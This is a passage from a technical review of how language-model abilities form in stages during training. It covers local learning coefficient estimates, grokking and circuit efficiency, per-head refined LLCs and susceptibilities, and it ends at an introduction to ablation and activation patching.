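|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from pairs of tokens (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common sequences of three or four tokens |
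| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads; in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing that the researchers could identify |

Hoogland and colleagues used a separate test for each entry in the last column. For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training text. The match was closest around the end of the stage, within 0.3 nats (the natural-logarithm units of the loss) of the best possible score. For LM2, they set the model's information about token positions to zero, which made almost no difference during LM1 but raised the loss from the start of LM2. For LM3 and LM4, they used random sequences to score each head for attention to the preceding token and for prefix matching.

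The stages are less sharply separated than in the table. The previous-token heads strengthened through LM3 and LM4. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect even earlier, writing to and reading from the same directions in the model's internal state during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of induction.

The second model was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression on examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained pairs (x, y) with y = t·x + noise, where t was a hidden vector drawn anew for each prompt. To predict the next y, the model had to estimate t from the earlier pairs. Because t averaged zero across prompts, the best prediction without using the earlier pairs was zero.

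| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions near zero, whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse predictions for unusually large inputs; some weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
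| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing that the researchers could identify |

Both models first learned to make the best prediction they could from the current token alone, and later learned to use context. This order fits theories of simplicity bias, but the falls in the LLC do not fit the usual sequence of rising complexity. SLT permits these falls, but no theory predicted when they would happen. In the regression model, part of the explanation may be that many weights in the normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between layers, went to zero. The output then stopped depending on many other parameters. The small fall during LM3 has no explanation yet.

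The method requires less judgement than picking out bumps by eye, but the boundaries still depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, how flat a stretch has to be to count as a plateau, and whether the slope is measured against the step number or its logarithm. Some matches between stages and internal changes could also be luck, because the search for those changes came after the division into stages. This is less of a concern because the tests for induction heads came from earlier work, and because measures of the loss surface's curvature missed three of the four boundaries in the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues also repeated the training with five random seeds. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every language run and LR1 to LR5 in every regression run, but in three of the five language runs the LLC curve split LM5 in two.

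### LLC estimates for models with billions of parameters

The LLC curve for the three-million-parameter model took about 200 hours to compute on one data-centre GPU. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended the measurements to Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a newer, more powerful GPU.

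The estimated LLC rose smoothly in every model above 70 million parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues did not divide the runs into stages. This might mean that large models develop more gradually, or that many small transitions overlap. But the measurements also began late. A Pythia training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the study's earliest checkpoint, at step 2,000, comes after about 4.2 billion tokens, when most of the window in which induction heads form has passed. The smooth curves are therefore no evidence against a plateau before or during that window. Even the full set of public Pythia checkpoints has only one in that window, because after step 1,000 they are 1,000 steps apart.

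No one knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues checked the estimates against how coarsely each model's parameters could be rounded. They found the smallest set of rounded values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. A model whose loss constrains its parameters tightly should need finer rounding. For each model, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC over a range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both quantities rise during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives curves of much the same shape. A stronger test would compare equally trained models that differ in complexity.

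Urdshals and colleagues also regard the estimates as unrealistic, because they come out in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of parameters. They add that the comparisons across checkpoints assume any bias from the sampler's settings stays roughly constant during training, which nobody has verified at this scale.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model can combine many measurements of a training run. In this model, the run is in one of a few hidden states at each checkpoint. Each state has typical values for the measured quantities, such as the average size of the weights, and fixed probabilities of staying in that state or moving to each of the others. A fitting procedure estimates these values and probabilities from one or more runs and then finds the most likely sequence of states, in which each change of state marks a stage boundary.

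Michael Hu and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 and drew the states and the moves between them as a "training map". Some runs passed through detour states that others skipped, and took longer to converge. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) built training maps for the smaller Pythia models from statistics of their parameters, and used the maps to look for early signs of unstable training. The hidden states have no built-in meaning, so researchers have to examine the checkpoints in each state to learn what the network can do there. The number of states is also a modelling choice.

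### Clustering the losses of individual examples

Suppose a model learns a thousand equally common skills at different moments, and each skill lowers the loss on its own examples by 1. Each one lowers the average loss by only 0.001, so the loss curve looks smooth. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to recover such events with POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation).

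The method splits up the loss twice. It follows each example separately, because different examples need different skills. It also divides each change in an example's loss among directions in parameter space, because a single example may need several skills that the network learns at different times. If b is a direction of length one, x an example and θ(t) the parameters at checkpoint t, the share belonging to b is approximately:

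(b · ∇L(x, θ(t))) × (b · (θ(t+1) − θ(t)))

The left-hand factor is how steeply this example's loss changes along b, and the right-hand factor is how far training moved along b. POLCA adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature at successive checkpoints, and drops any along which training did not reduce the average loss. For each remaining direction, it sums each example's shares over time and clusters examples whose resulting curves have similar shapes.

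Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a nine-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions of the answer, but not the examples that required carrying a 1. Such examples made up at most 51 per cent of any cluster, compared with 97 per cent of the best POLCA cluster. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the POLCA clusters matched grammatical patterns, and some of their POLCA curves fell abruptly while the ordinary loss on the same examples declined smoothly.

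The arithmetic result is good evidence that the method can find a real skill, because the researchers knew in advance which sums required carrying. It is weaker evidence that the skill appeared suddenly. POLCA dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, however gentle, because the rule sets no minimum sharpness. POLCA calls the breakthrough hidden if that point comes after the overall loss has flattened. By this rule, 36 per cent of its clusters had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves. For the Wikipedia text, the researchers chose the final cluster labels by reading examples, which leaves more room for interpretation. The method is also impractical for large models for now, since it needs curvature calculations that take a lot of computation and very frequent checkpoints, one every 20 steps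 in the arithmetic experiment.

### Following features through training

Researchers can also track what a network represents. A sparse autoencoder expresses the network's activity at one layer as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each feature has a plain meaning, such as "this text is French". Features are hard to match across checkpoints when each checkpoint has its own autoencoder, because feature 12 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 12 in the next. Barez and colleagues also list instability across random seeds as a failure mode of sparse autoencoders, so a feature may seem to vanish when only the dictionary has changed.

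A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together:

h(t) ≈ Σ f_i · d_i(t)

Here h(t) is the network's activity at checkpoint t on some input. The strength f_i of feature i is the same at every checkpoint, but its direction d_i(t) may differ. If the length of d_i(t) stays near zero until step 5,000 and then grows, feature i formed around step 5,000. If d_i(t) later rotates, the network has changed how it represents the feature. Because the strengths are shared, the crosscoder may wrongly represent a gradual change in the inputs that activate a feature as one feature disappearing and another forming.

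*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses crosscoders to track the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's last internal state into a score for each possible token. The study covers 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models (160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and from OLMo-2-7B, an open model with a different architecture. For Pythia, 20 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000 and only eight come from step 47,000 onwards. Those eight are about 14,000 steps apart on average, so the method can date early features far more precisely than late ones.

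Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured the overall geometry of a model's representations. For each document and layer, they calculated how far the document's tokens lie, on average, from those of other documents, and in how many directions the tokens vary. As text passed through the layers of eight trained models from five families, these two numbers settled in the same small region. In most of the 156 networks with random parameters, they drifted elsewhere. During the training of Pythia-1.4B, the layers began to pull representations towards that region, a change that Song and colleagues call a phase transition. The measure distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one without using its output, but it does not identify any ability that appeared at the transition.

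### Whether stages recur in other runs

A stage that appears in only one run is weak evidence about training in general. In the largest test of whether stages recur across runs, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, which range from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each copy had new starting weights and a new data order. Including the originals, this gave 50 runs.

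In nearly all the runs, accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to rise around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, close to where Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads forming. Simple classifiers that extract grammatical and semantic information from the models' internal states also began to improve then, and most levelled off around step 10,000. The only two outliers were runs of the 410-million-parameter model, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. After step 3,000, van der Wal and colleagues tested accuracy only every 10,000 steps, so they could have missed shorter stages.

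The runs agreed less about individual answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same model scored about 0.7 near step 1,000. By step 10,000 this had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed. So two runs can pass through the same stages on the same schedule and still answer many questions differently. The early models may have agreed more because they all relied on simple frequencies.

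Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, asked whether stages also recur in networks of a different design. They compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with n-gram probabilities, which are calculated by counting how often each word follows the preceding n − 1 words. Predictions first matched single-word frequencies best, then those of word pairs, then those of longer sequences of up to five words, and moved away from the shorter statistics as they approached the longer ones. This held for transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and for Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures without transformer-style attention heads. When the researchers trained all three types on the same data in the same order, the probabilities that any two models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or more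 from step 80 onwards.

These behavioural stages apparently come from the statistics of text rather than from particular components. Mamba has no attention heads, so if it passes through the same stages as a transformer, observing them in a transformer doesn't show which mechanism produced them. The high correlations are also compatible with the disagreement between Pythia runs, because models can assign similar probabilities to most words and still differ on a question where two answers are almost equally likely.

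### Abilities that appear and then fade

A stage can remove an ability as well as add one. During stages LR3 and LR4, Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer became slightly more accurate on typical prompts, but its in-context learning deteriorated on prompts with unusually large inputs. The test loss fell throughout, so anyone tracking only that loss would have missed the deterioration. In the multi-seed Pythia runs, accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, and it dropped most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to saturation, in which a small model's internal states have too few dimensions for the output it has to produce.

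In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers on a synthetic task that a network could solve either by using examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or by memorising the answers in its weights. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to memorisation, while the training loss kept falling. A penalty on large weights helped in-context learning last longer. In 2025 Liam Carroll and colleagues found a similar shift using regression prompts drawn from a limited set of tasks. When the number of tasks was intermediate, the transformer first learned a general method that also worked on new tasks, and later specialised in the ones it had seen.

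Carroll and colleagues attributed this to the trade-off between loss and complexity. The general solution is simpler but slightly less accurate on the training tasks, so the specialised one should overtake it as data accumulate, as solution B overtook A in the free energy example. An ability can fade this way even though nothing in training penalised it directly. A test at the end of training would find no trace of it, while a test halfway through could suggest that the finished network will handle unfamiliar inputs better than it actually does.

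### Whether sudden emergence is an artefact of the metric

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities seem to emerge suddenly only because of how researchers score them. Their examples mostly compared models of different sizes, but the same argument applies to checkpoints. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently with probability p, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. The expected score is then p^10.

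| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On an all-or-nothing score, steady progress in p looks like a long period of failure followed by a rapid rise, even if no new mechanism forms when the rise begins. The score still matters to users, who may have no use for a program with one wrong character, but it is a poor indicator of when something changed inside the network.

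One way to test whether a sudden jump comes from a threshold in the metric is to measure the same ability with a continuous metric. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even when the metric is continuous. The in-context learning score is also continuous, since it is a difference between two losses, and it more than doubled within perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of a large model's training. The choice of time axis can exaggerate such a jump, because most things change quickly at the start of training and the data seen so far doubled during that same window. The bump in the loss is harder to explain this way, because a loss that only fell quickly at the start would slow down steadily and not speed up again.

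A threshold can make steady progress look like a jump, but an average can also hide jumps that did occur, as the example with a thousand skills shows. The dispute therefore has no general answer. For induction heads, the evidence favours a real and fairly rapid change, at least in the models studied. Settling the question for most abilities of large models would require a continuous measure, closely spaced checkpoints and separate curves for different kinds of example.

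### Changing together and causing

Induction heads and in-context learning appeared in the same window in dozens of models, so coincidence is unlikely. But Olsson and colleagues suggest that a third change could have produced both. The model may at that point learn to pass information from the heads of one layer to those of the next. Induction heads depend on this, and other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning might too. The suggestion is more plausible because Hoogland and colleagues saw connections between heads in LM2 before the induction heads appeared.

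Widely spaced checkpoints add to the problem. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, and any two events that fall between the same two checkpoints look simultaneous. When the order of events is clear, it can rule out some causes, because a component that forms after an ability cannot have caused it. But this requires measuring the component and the ability with equal sensitivity, since a weak attention head may already help the model before its attention pattern is strong enough to detect.

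The LLC raises a similar difficulty. Hoogland and colleagues call the match between the LLC curve and the network's internal changes suggestive, and leave the question of cause to later work. A new mechanism changes which parameters affect the loss, so the LLC would probably change even if the shape of the loss surface did not control development.

Checkpoints from two training runs could give the same curves for the loss, the in-context learning score and the LLC even if in-context learning had a different cause in each run. In the first, induction heads might produce most of it. In the second, better communication between layers might produce both the heads and in-context learning, with the heads contributing little. If someone prevented the heads from forming but left communication between layers intact, in-context learning would largely disappear from the first run and survive in the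 second.

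## Tracing a stage to parts of the network

Two training runs can produce the same training curves for different reasons, so knowing when a change happened does not identify which parts of the network caused it. The components that changed at about the same time are candidates, but in a large model that may be most of them. The search is easiest when researchers already understand the finished mechanism, because they can look for it in every earlier checkpoint. One of the few mechanisms they understand that well is how a small transformer adds numbers.

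### Grokking and the trigonometric algorithm

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising from it. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. The network soon answers every training example correctly but fails on new ones. Much later, after further training on the same data, it becomes accurate on new examples too.

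In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer solves one such task. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 20 give 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs.

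The network treats addition as rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock face. It first converts each number into an angle, using a frequency w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two angles with standard trigonometric identities, such as:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output layer gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c is correct. Sums above 112 wrap around because 113 steps make a whole number of turns.

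With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer off by 8 gets 0.998 of the maximum score. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all reach their maximum together only at the correct answer. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 about 1.4.

This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. In the finished network, therefore, each of the five frequencies is necessary for the task and the five together are sufficient, which is a much clearer result than researchers usually get.

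Nanda and colleagues turned these two ablations into progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the trigonometric algorithm begins to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

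| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The algorithm formed over about 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The test loss dropped only during cleanup, when weight decay (a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters) removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

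A steady change inside the network can therefore produce a jump in its accuracy. Suppose, on some unseen pair, the memorising part's score for a wrong answer falls steadily from 10 to 0, while the algorithm's score for the right answer rises steadily from 0 to 10. The network's answer switches from wrong to right when the two scores cross.

Both progress measures require the finished network, because they depend on which five frequencies it ends up using. Nanda and colleagues say they had no way to predict when the test loss would drop. Working backwards can also hide mechanisms that the network later abandoned. The final network still represented its inputs at a sixth frequency that its later parts hardly used. If that frequency mattered earlier in training, the restricted loss would not show it.

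The measures are also specific to one algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn modular addition by other algorithms, which restricted loss was not designed to detect. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures.

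### Competition between memorising and generalising

The progress measures show when the algorithm replaced memorisation but not why. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the replacement to weight decay, which makes the full training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the overall size of the parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which normally takes larger parameters. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high confidence with a small norm. Training can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

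A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already handles the new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. There should therefore be a critical training set size above which the generalising circuit is more efficient. Grokking occurs above that size if the generalising circuit is also learned more slowly. In a simulation with one hard-coded circuit of each kind, the test loss fell without a delay when both circuits were learned at the same speed, and it never fell when the generalising circuit was less efficient.

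Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on modular addition, the first of which concerned efficiency. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence, but networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm did not.

The next two predictions concerned what they call ungrokking, in which a network with perfect test accuracy loses it after further training on a small part of the original data. The theory predicted that test accuracy would drop sharply below a certain dataset size, and that the strength of weight decay would not change the final accuracy, because it does not affect which circuit is more efficient. Both predictions held, and accuracy below the threshold fell to almost zero. The network had already answered every example in the smaller dataset correctly, so nothing in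 that data contradicted the algorithm. A network can therefore lose a general ability without being trained on a counterexample to it.

The fourth prediction was that training near the critical size could leave both circuits active and produce partial generalisation. At least six of 200 runs ended this way, and Varma and colleagues show one that reached 83 per cent test accuracy. These runs support the theory less strongly than the ungrokking results do, because the theory allowed partial generalisation but did not require it.

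The explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is then slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient circuits. They also suggest that efficiency explains why weight decay helped in-context learning persist in Aaditya Singh's synthetic task.

The account is harder to apply to a language model. It relies on a gap between solutions that are quick to learn but inefficient and solutions that are slower to learn but efficient. A language model has many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other tasks, and these probably vary widely in how fast they are learned and how efficient they are. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

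Language models do show a similar order of events, however. According to Barez and colleagues, Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues found in 2025 that attention-based circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, and that this knowledge then improved rapidly. In 2024 Angelica Chen and colleagues saw attention heads begin to follow grammatical relations before a model improved on a grammar test. A flat score is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't changing internally. These observations fit the idea that the circuits supported the later abilities, but the order alone doesn't establish it.

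### Refined LLCs for single heads

Researchers don't fully understand the mechanisms behind most abilities, so they can't build progress measures from them. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used a measure that doesn't require this understanding. They studied the same two-layer, attention-only language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages LM1 to LM5, but estimated a separate local learning coefficient (LLC) for each of its 16 attention heads.

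They refined the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC keeps every parameter fixed except those of one component, V, and asks how tightly the loss constrains that component. The data-refined LLC calculates the loss on a chosen kind of text, q′, instead of the training data. The two can be combined:

λ(w*; V, q′)

To estimate it, the sampler moves only the parameters in V and uses the loss on q′. A high value roughly means that the component holds a lot of information about the patterns in that text.

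The weight-refined curves for the 16 heads looked similar early in training and then separated. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' functions. Two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token and two were induction heads. The other eleven mainly helped predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "neither ... nor". Wang and colleagues had identified these functions separately, by looking at where each head attended and which predictions worsened most when they ablated it.

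In the second layer, the heads with the highest LLC values had memorised the most multigrams. Heads that followed a short rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower values. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a measure of information. Sixteen heads are a small sample, though several clustering algorithms supported the grouping.

Changing the data used for the estimates separated the heads further. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher values on code than on ordinary training text, and heads that stored English phrases to have lower ones. The estimates matched both predictions. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (the number before the colon is the layer, counting from 0), ended training with nearly equal values on ordinary text, but 1:6 had a much higher value on code. Ablation supported this distinction,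 since removing 1:6 did the most damage to predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The curves for code also showed that 1:7 formed several thousand steps before 1:6, so what looked like one stage in the whole network included two separate events.

The refined LLC also led to a previously undescribed mechanism. Wang and colleagues measured each head's LLC on text whose statistics came from a one-layer transformer. Such a model can predict only fairly simple multigrams, so the LLC on this text reflects how much information the head holds about them. During LM3, this LLC began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads and rise for the second-layer ones. In LM5 it began to fall for the second-layer heads too, but less steeply. The researchers suspected that the first-layer heads were losing simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the second layer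 instead.

Wang and colleagues tested this with other methods. Ablating head 0:7 at step 8,500 affected a different set of multigrams than ablating it at the end of training, when it mainly hurt the prediction of closing brackets. Head 1:5 also specialised in closing brackets. They then replaced the first-layer multigram heads' activity with its average, but only in the input to 1:5. Around the time of the suspected change, this began to damage the prediction of closing brackets in nested text, such as a quotation inside parentheses. By the end of training, it had little effect on simple brackets. They also compared the heads' weights and found that the connection between the two groups strengthened during LM4. They call the result a multigram circuit. Most of the evidence for it comes from these tests, though the refined LLC suggested where to look.

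The values for the first-layer heads were still falling in LM5, where Hoogland and colleagues had found no identifiable change. Measuring individual heads can reveal reorganisation that a whole-network curve does not. But the method needs separate sampling for every head and checkpoint. It also shares the weaknesses of the ordinary LLC, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values. They also analysed the induction circuit in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but Barez and colleagues say the approach has been demonstrated only on toy models.

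### How susceptibilities work

A data-refined LLC compares a head's values on two kinds of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how a head would respond to a very small change in the training data, such as making one token more likely after a particular context. They call this a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material responds to a small outside influence such as a magnetic field.

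Suppose q is the original data distribution and q′ is another, for example computer code. Mixing in a small share h of the new data gives:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

As in the Bayesian theory of stages, parameter settings near the checkpoint have a posterior distribution, which shifts when the data changes. For a component C, φ_C is the rise in the original loss when only C's parameters move away from their values at the checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ_C changes with h, divided by nβ, the same scale factor as in the LLC estimate.

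Measuring it requires no retraining. The new data multiply the posterior weight of each parameter setting by exp(−nβhΔL), where ΔL is the setting's loss on q′ minus its loss on q. Settings that do relatively well on the new data gain weight. For small h, the average of φ_C changes by −nβh times its covariance with ΔL, and dividing by nβh gives:

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. A researcher can therefore sample parameter settings around the existing checkpoint, record both quantities for each sample and calculate the susceptibility. For one token y after a context x, the formula becomes:

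χ_xy = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token and L is the average loss.

For example, suppose the sampler visits two settings equally often, the checkpoint itself and a setting in which one attention head has been changed. The change raises the average loss by 0.02 and the loss on the token by 0.10, a difference of 0.08. The covariance is then 0.0004 and the susceptibility is −0.0004. The negative sign means that damaging the head hurts this prediction more than the average prediction, so the head probably supports it. If the loss on the token had instead fallen by 0.06, the susceptibility would be +0.0004, a sign that the head normally makes the token less likely. Baker and colleagues call the first role expression and the second suppression.

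### Finding structure in the response matrix

A single susceptibility reveals little, so researchers collect many in a matrix X, with one row for each token in its context and one column for each component. After adjusting the columns to a common scale, they use principal component analysis to write the matrix as a sum of simpler patterns:

X ≈ σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, u lists how strongly each token takes part in the pattern, v lists how strongly each attention head does, and σ is the pattern's overall size. Each term thus links a group of tokens to a group of heads, but researchers still have to work out what the members of each group have in common.

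Baker and colleagues applied this to the same two-layer model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and analysing each layer separately. The first pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. All the heads contributed about equally to it, and in the data it mainly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent of the variance, respectively, but it separated the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the current-token head from all the others. In the data, it separated repeated sequences from word endings. A weaker third pattern partly matched the heads that predict closing brackets.

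The researchers found the same division between the induction circuit and the other heads in four separately trained models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The method did not use a definition of an induction head, but the researchers recognised the second pattern because earlier work had already identified the circuit. Someone without that knowledge might have dismissed a pattern that explained so little of the variance. The susceptibilities correlated very weakly with the effects of ablation on individual tokens, so the two methods measure different things.

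In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the susceptibilities through training. They represented each token by its 16 values, one per head, and used a program called UMAP to draw tokens with similar values close together. The tokens, coloured by type, formed a long, thin shape that the researchers named the "rainbow serpent". The values for repeated sequences rose slowly from around step 2,000 and quickly from shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the serpent thickened as these sequences separated from other tokens. This timing matches earlier tests of the induction heads, including the slow start, which barely shows in the in-context learning score.

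The drawing also showed an unexpected "spacing fin", formed by spaces and line breaks, some of which had moved away from the main body by the end of LM3. Tokens farther out along the fin tended to follow longer runs of spaces, sometimes hundreds. This suggests that the model had learned to count spaces, perhaps with many heads at once, but the researchers do not know how. The average susceptibilities also changed with the number of preceding spaces, which is better evidence than the drawing because UMAP can distort distances. The way the model's tokeniser splits text probably made spaces unusually important. The broad arrangement recurred in all four models, even though they used different heads for tasks such as induction.

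In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Pythia-14M, and replaced visual inspection with a clustering algorithm. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens, linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many internal links and few external ones. They found 510 interpretable clusters. For example, full stops that ended sentences were in a different cluster from decimal points. They argue that tokens should have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned the pattern.

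Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, and the clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that they are artefacts of one small model or one method. But the clusters are groups of tokens, so finding one does not by itself identify the heads responsible for it. Gordon and colleagues also analysed a finished model, but their theory implies that the response to a pattern should be near zero before the model learns it. Following the clusters across checkpoints could test this.

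Most of these findings describe structure after it has formed, but Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used susceptibilities to make a prediction. They trained a transformer to generate grids of filled and empty cells in which the filled cells always connected the bottom to the top. They predicted from the susceptibilities that sparser grids would make this rule easier to learn, and new models trained on more of these sparser grids learned it faster. They tracked the loss on a dataset, so the experiment supports using susceptibilities to guide the choice of data but does not test whether they can locate a component. Patterning, a method proposed by Wang and Murfet, reverses the calculation to find data that would produce a chosen internal change.

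The estimates still depend on the sampler, and Baker and colleagues say the effect of its settings is poorly understood. They expect the method to work on larger models, but it needs more compute as the number of components grows because each one needs its own samples.

### Changes that do not belong to one component

A head's role can change during training, so tracking one head can be misleading even if every measurement is accurate. Head 0:7 went from handling one set of multigrams to supporting bracket matching. Barez and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt in which some induction heads became function vector heads, which represent the task illustrated by a prompt's examples.

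Conversely, the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, as Curt Tigges and colleagues found in 2024. If one induction head weakens as another takes over, tracking only the first would make the model seem to be losing the ability. Testing every head for the same function at each checkpoint would show that the ability had moved to another head. An explanation that names a type of head is therefore more likely to hold at other checkpoints than one that names a specific head, such as 1:6.

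There may also be no single component that changes when a stage occurs. In controlled experiments in 2024, Singh and colleagues found that many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and that their combined contributions produced a sharp change in the model's behaviour. Researchers looking for one head that changed suddenly could then find none, or attribute the whole effect to the head that changed fastest.

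## Removing and isolating parts of the finished network

A component can change sharply during the training stage in which a behaviour appears, even if the behaviour does not depend on that component. Researchers test for dependence by interfering with the component while the trained network runs and recording the effect on the output.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest test is zero ablation, which replaces the component's output with zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies between those inputs.

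The measured effect of ablating a component can depend heavily on what replaces its output. Ji and colleagues ablated eight first-layer attention heads together in Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task. Without ablation, the model scored the correct closing bracket 3.56 higher than a wrong one. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros reduced this lead by 1.78, but replacing each head's output with its average at each position reduced it by only 0.14.

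Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on one prompt and save its internal activity.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one component's activity with the saved version.
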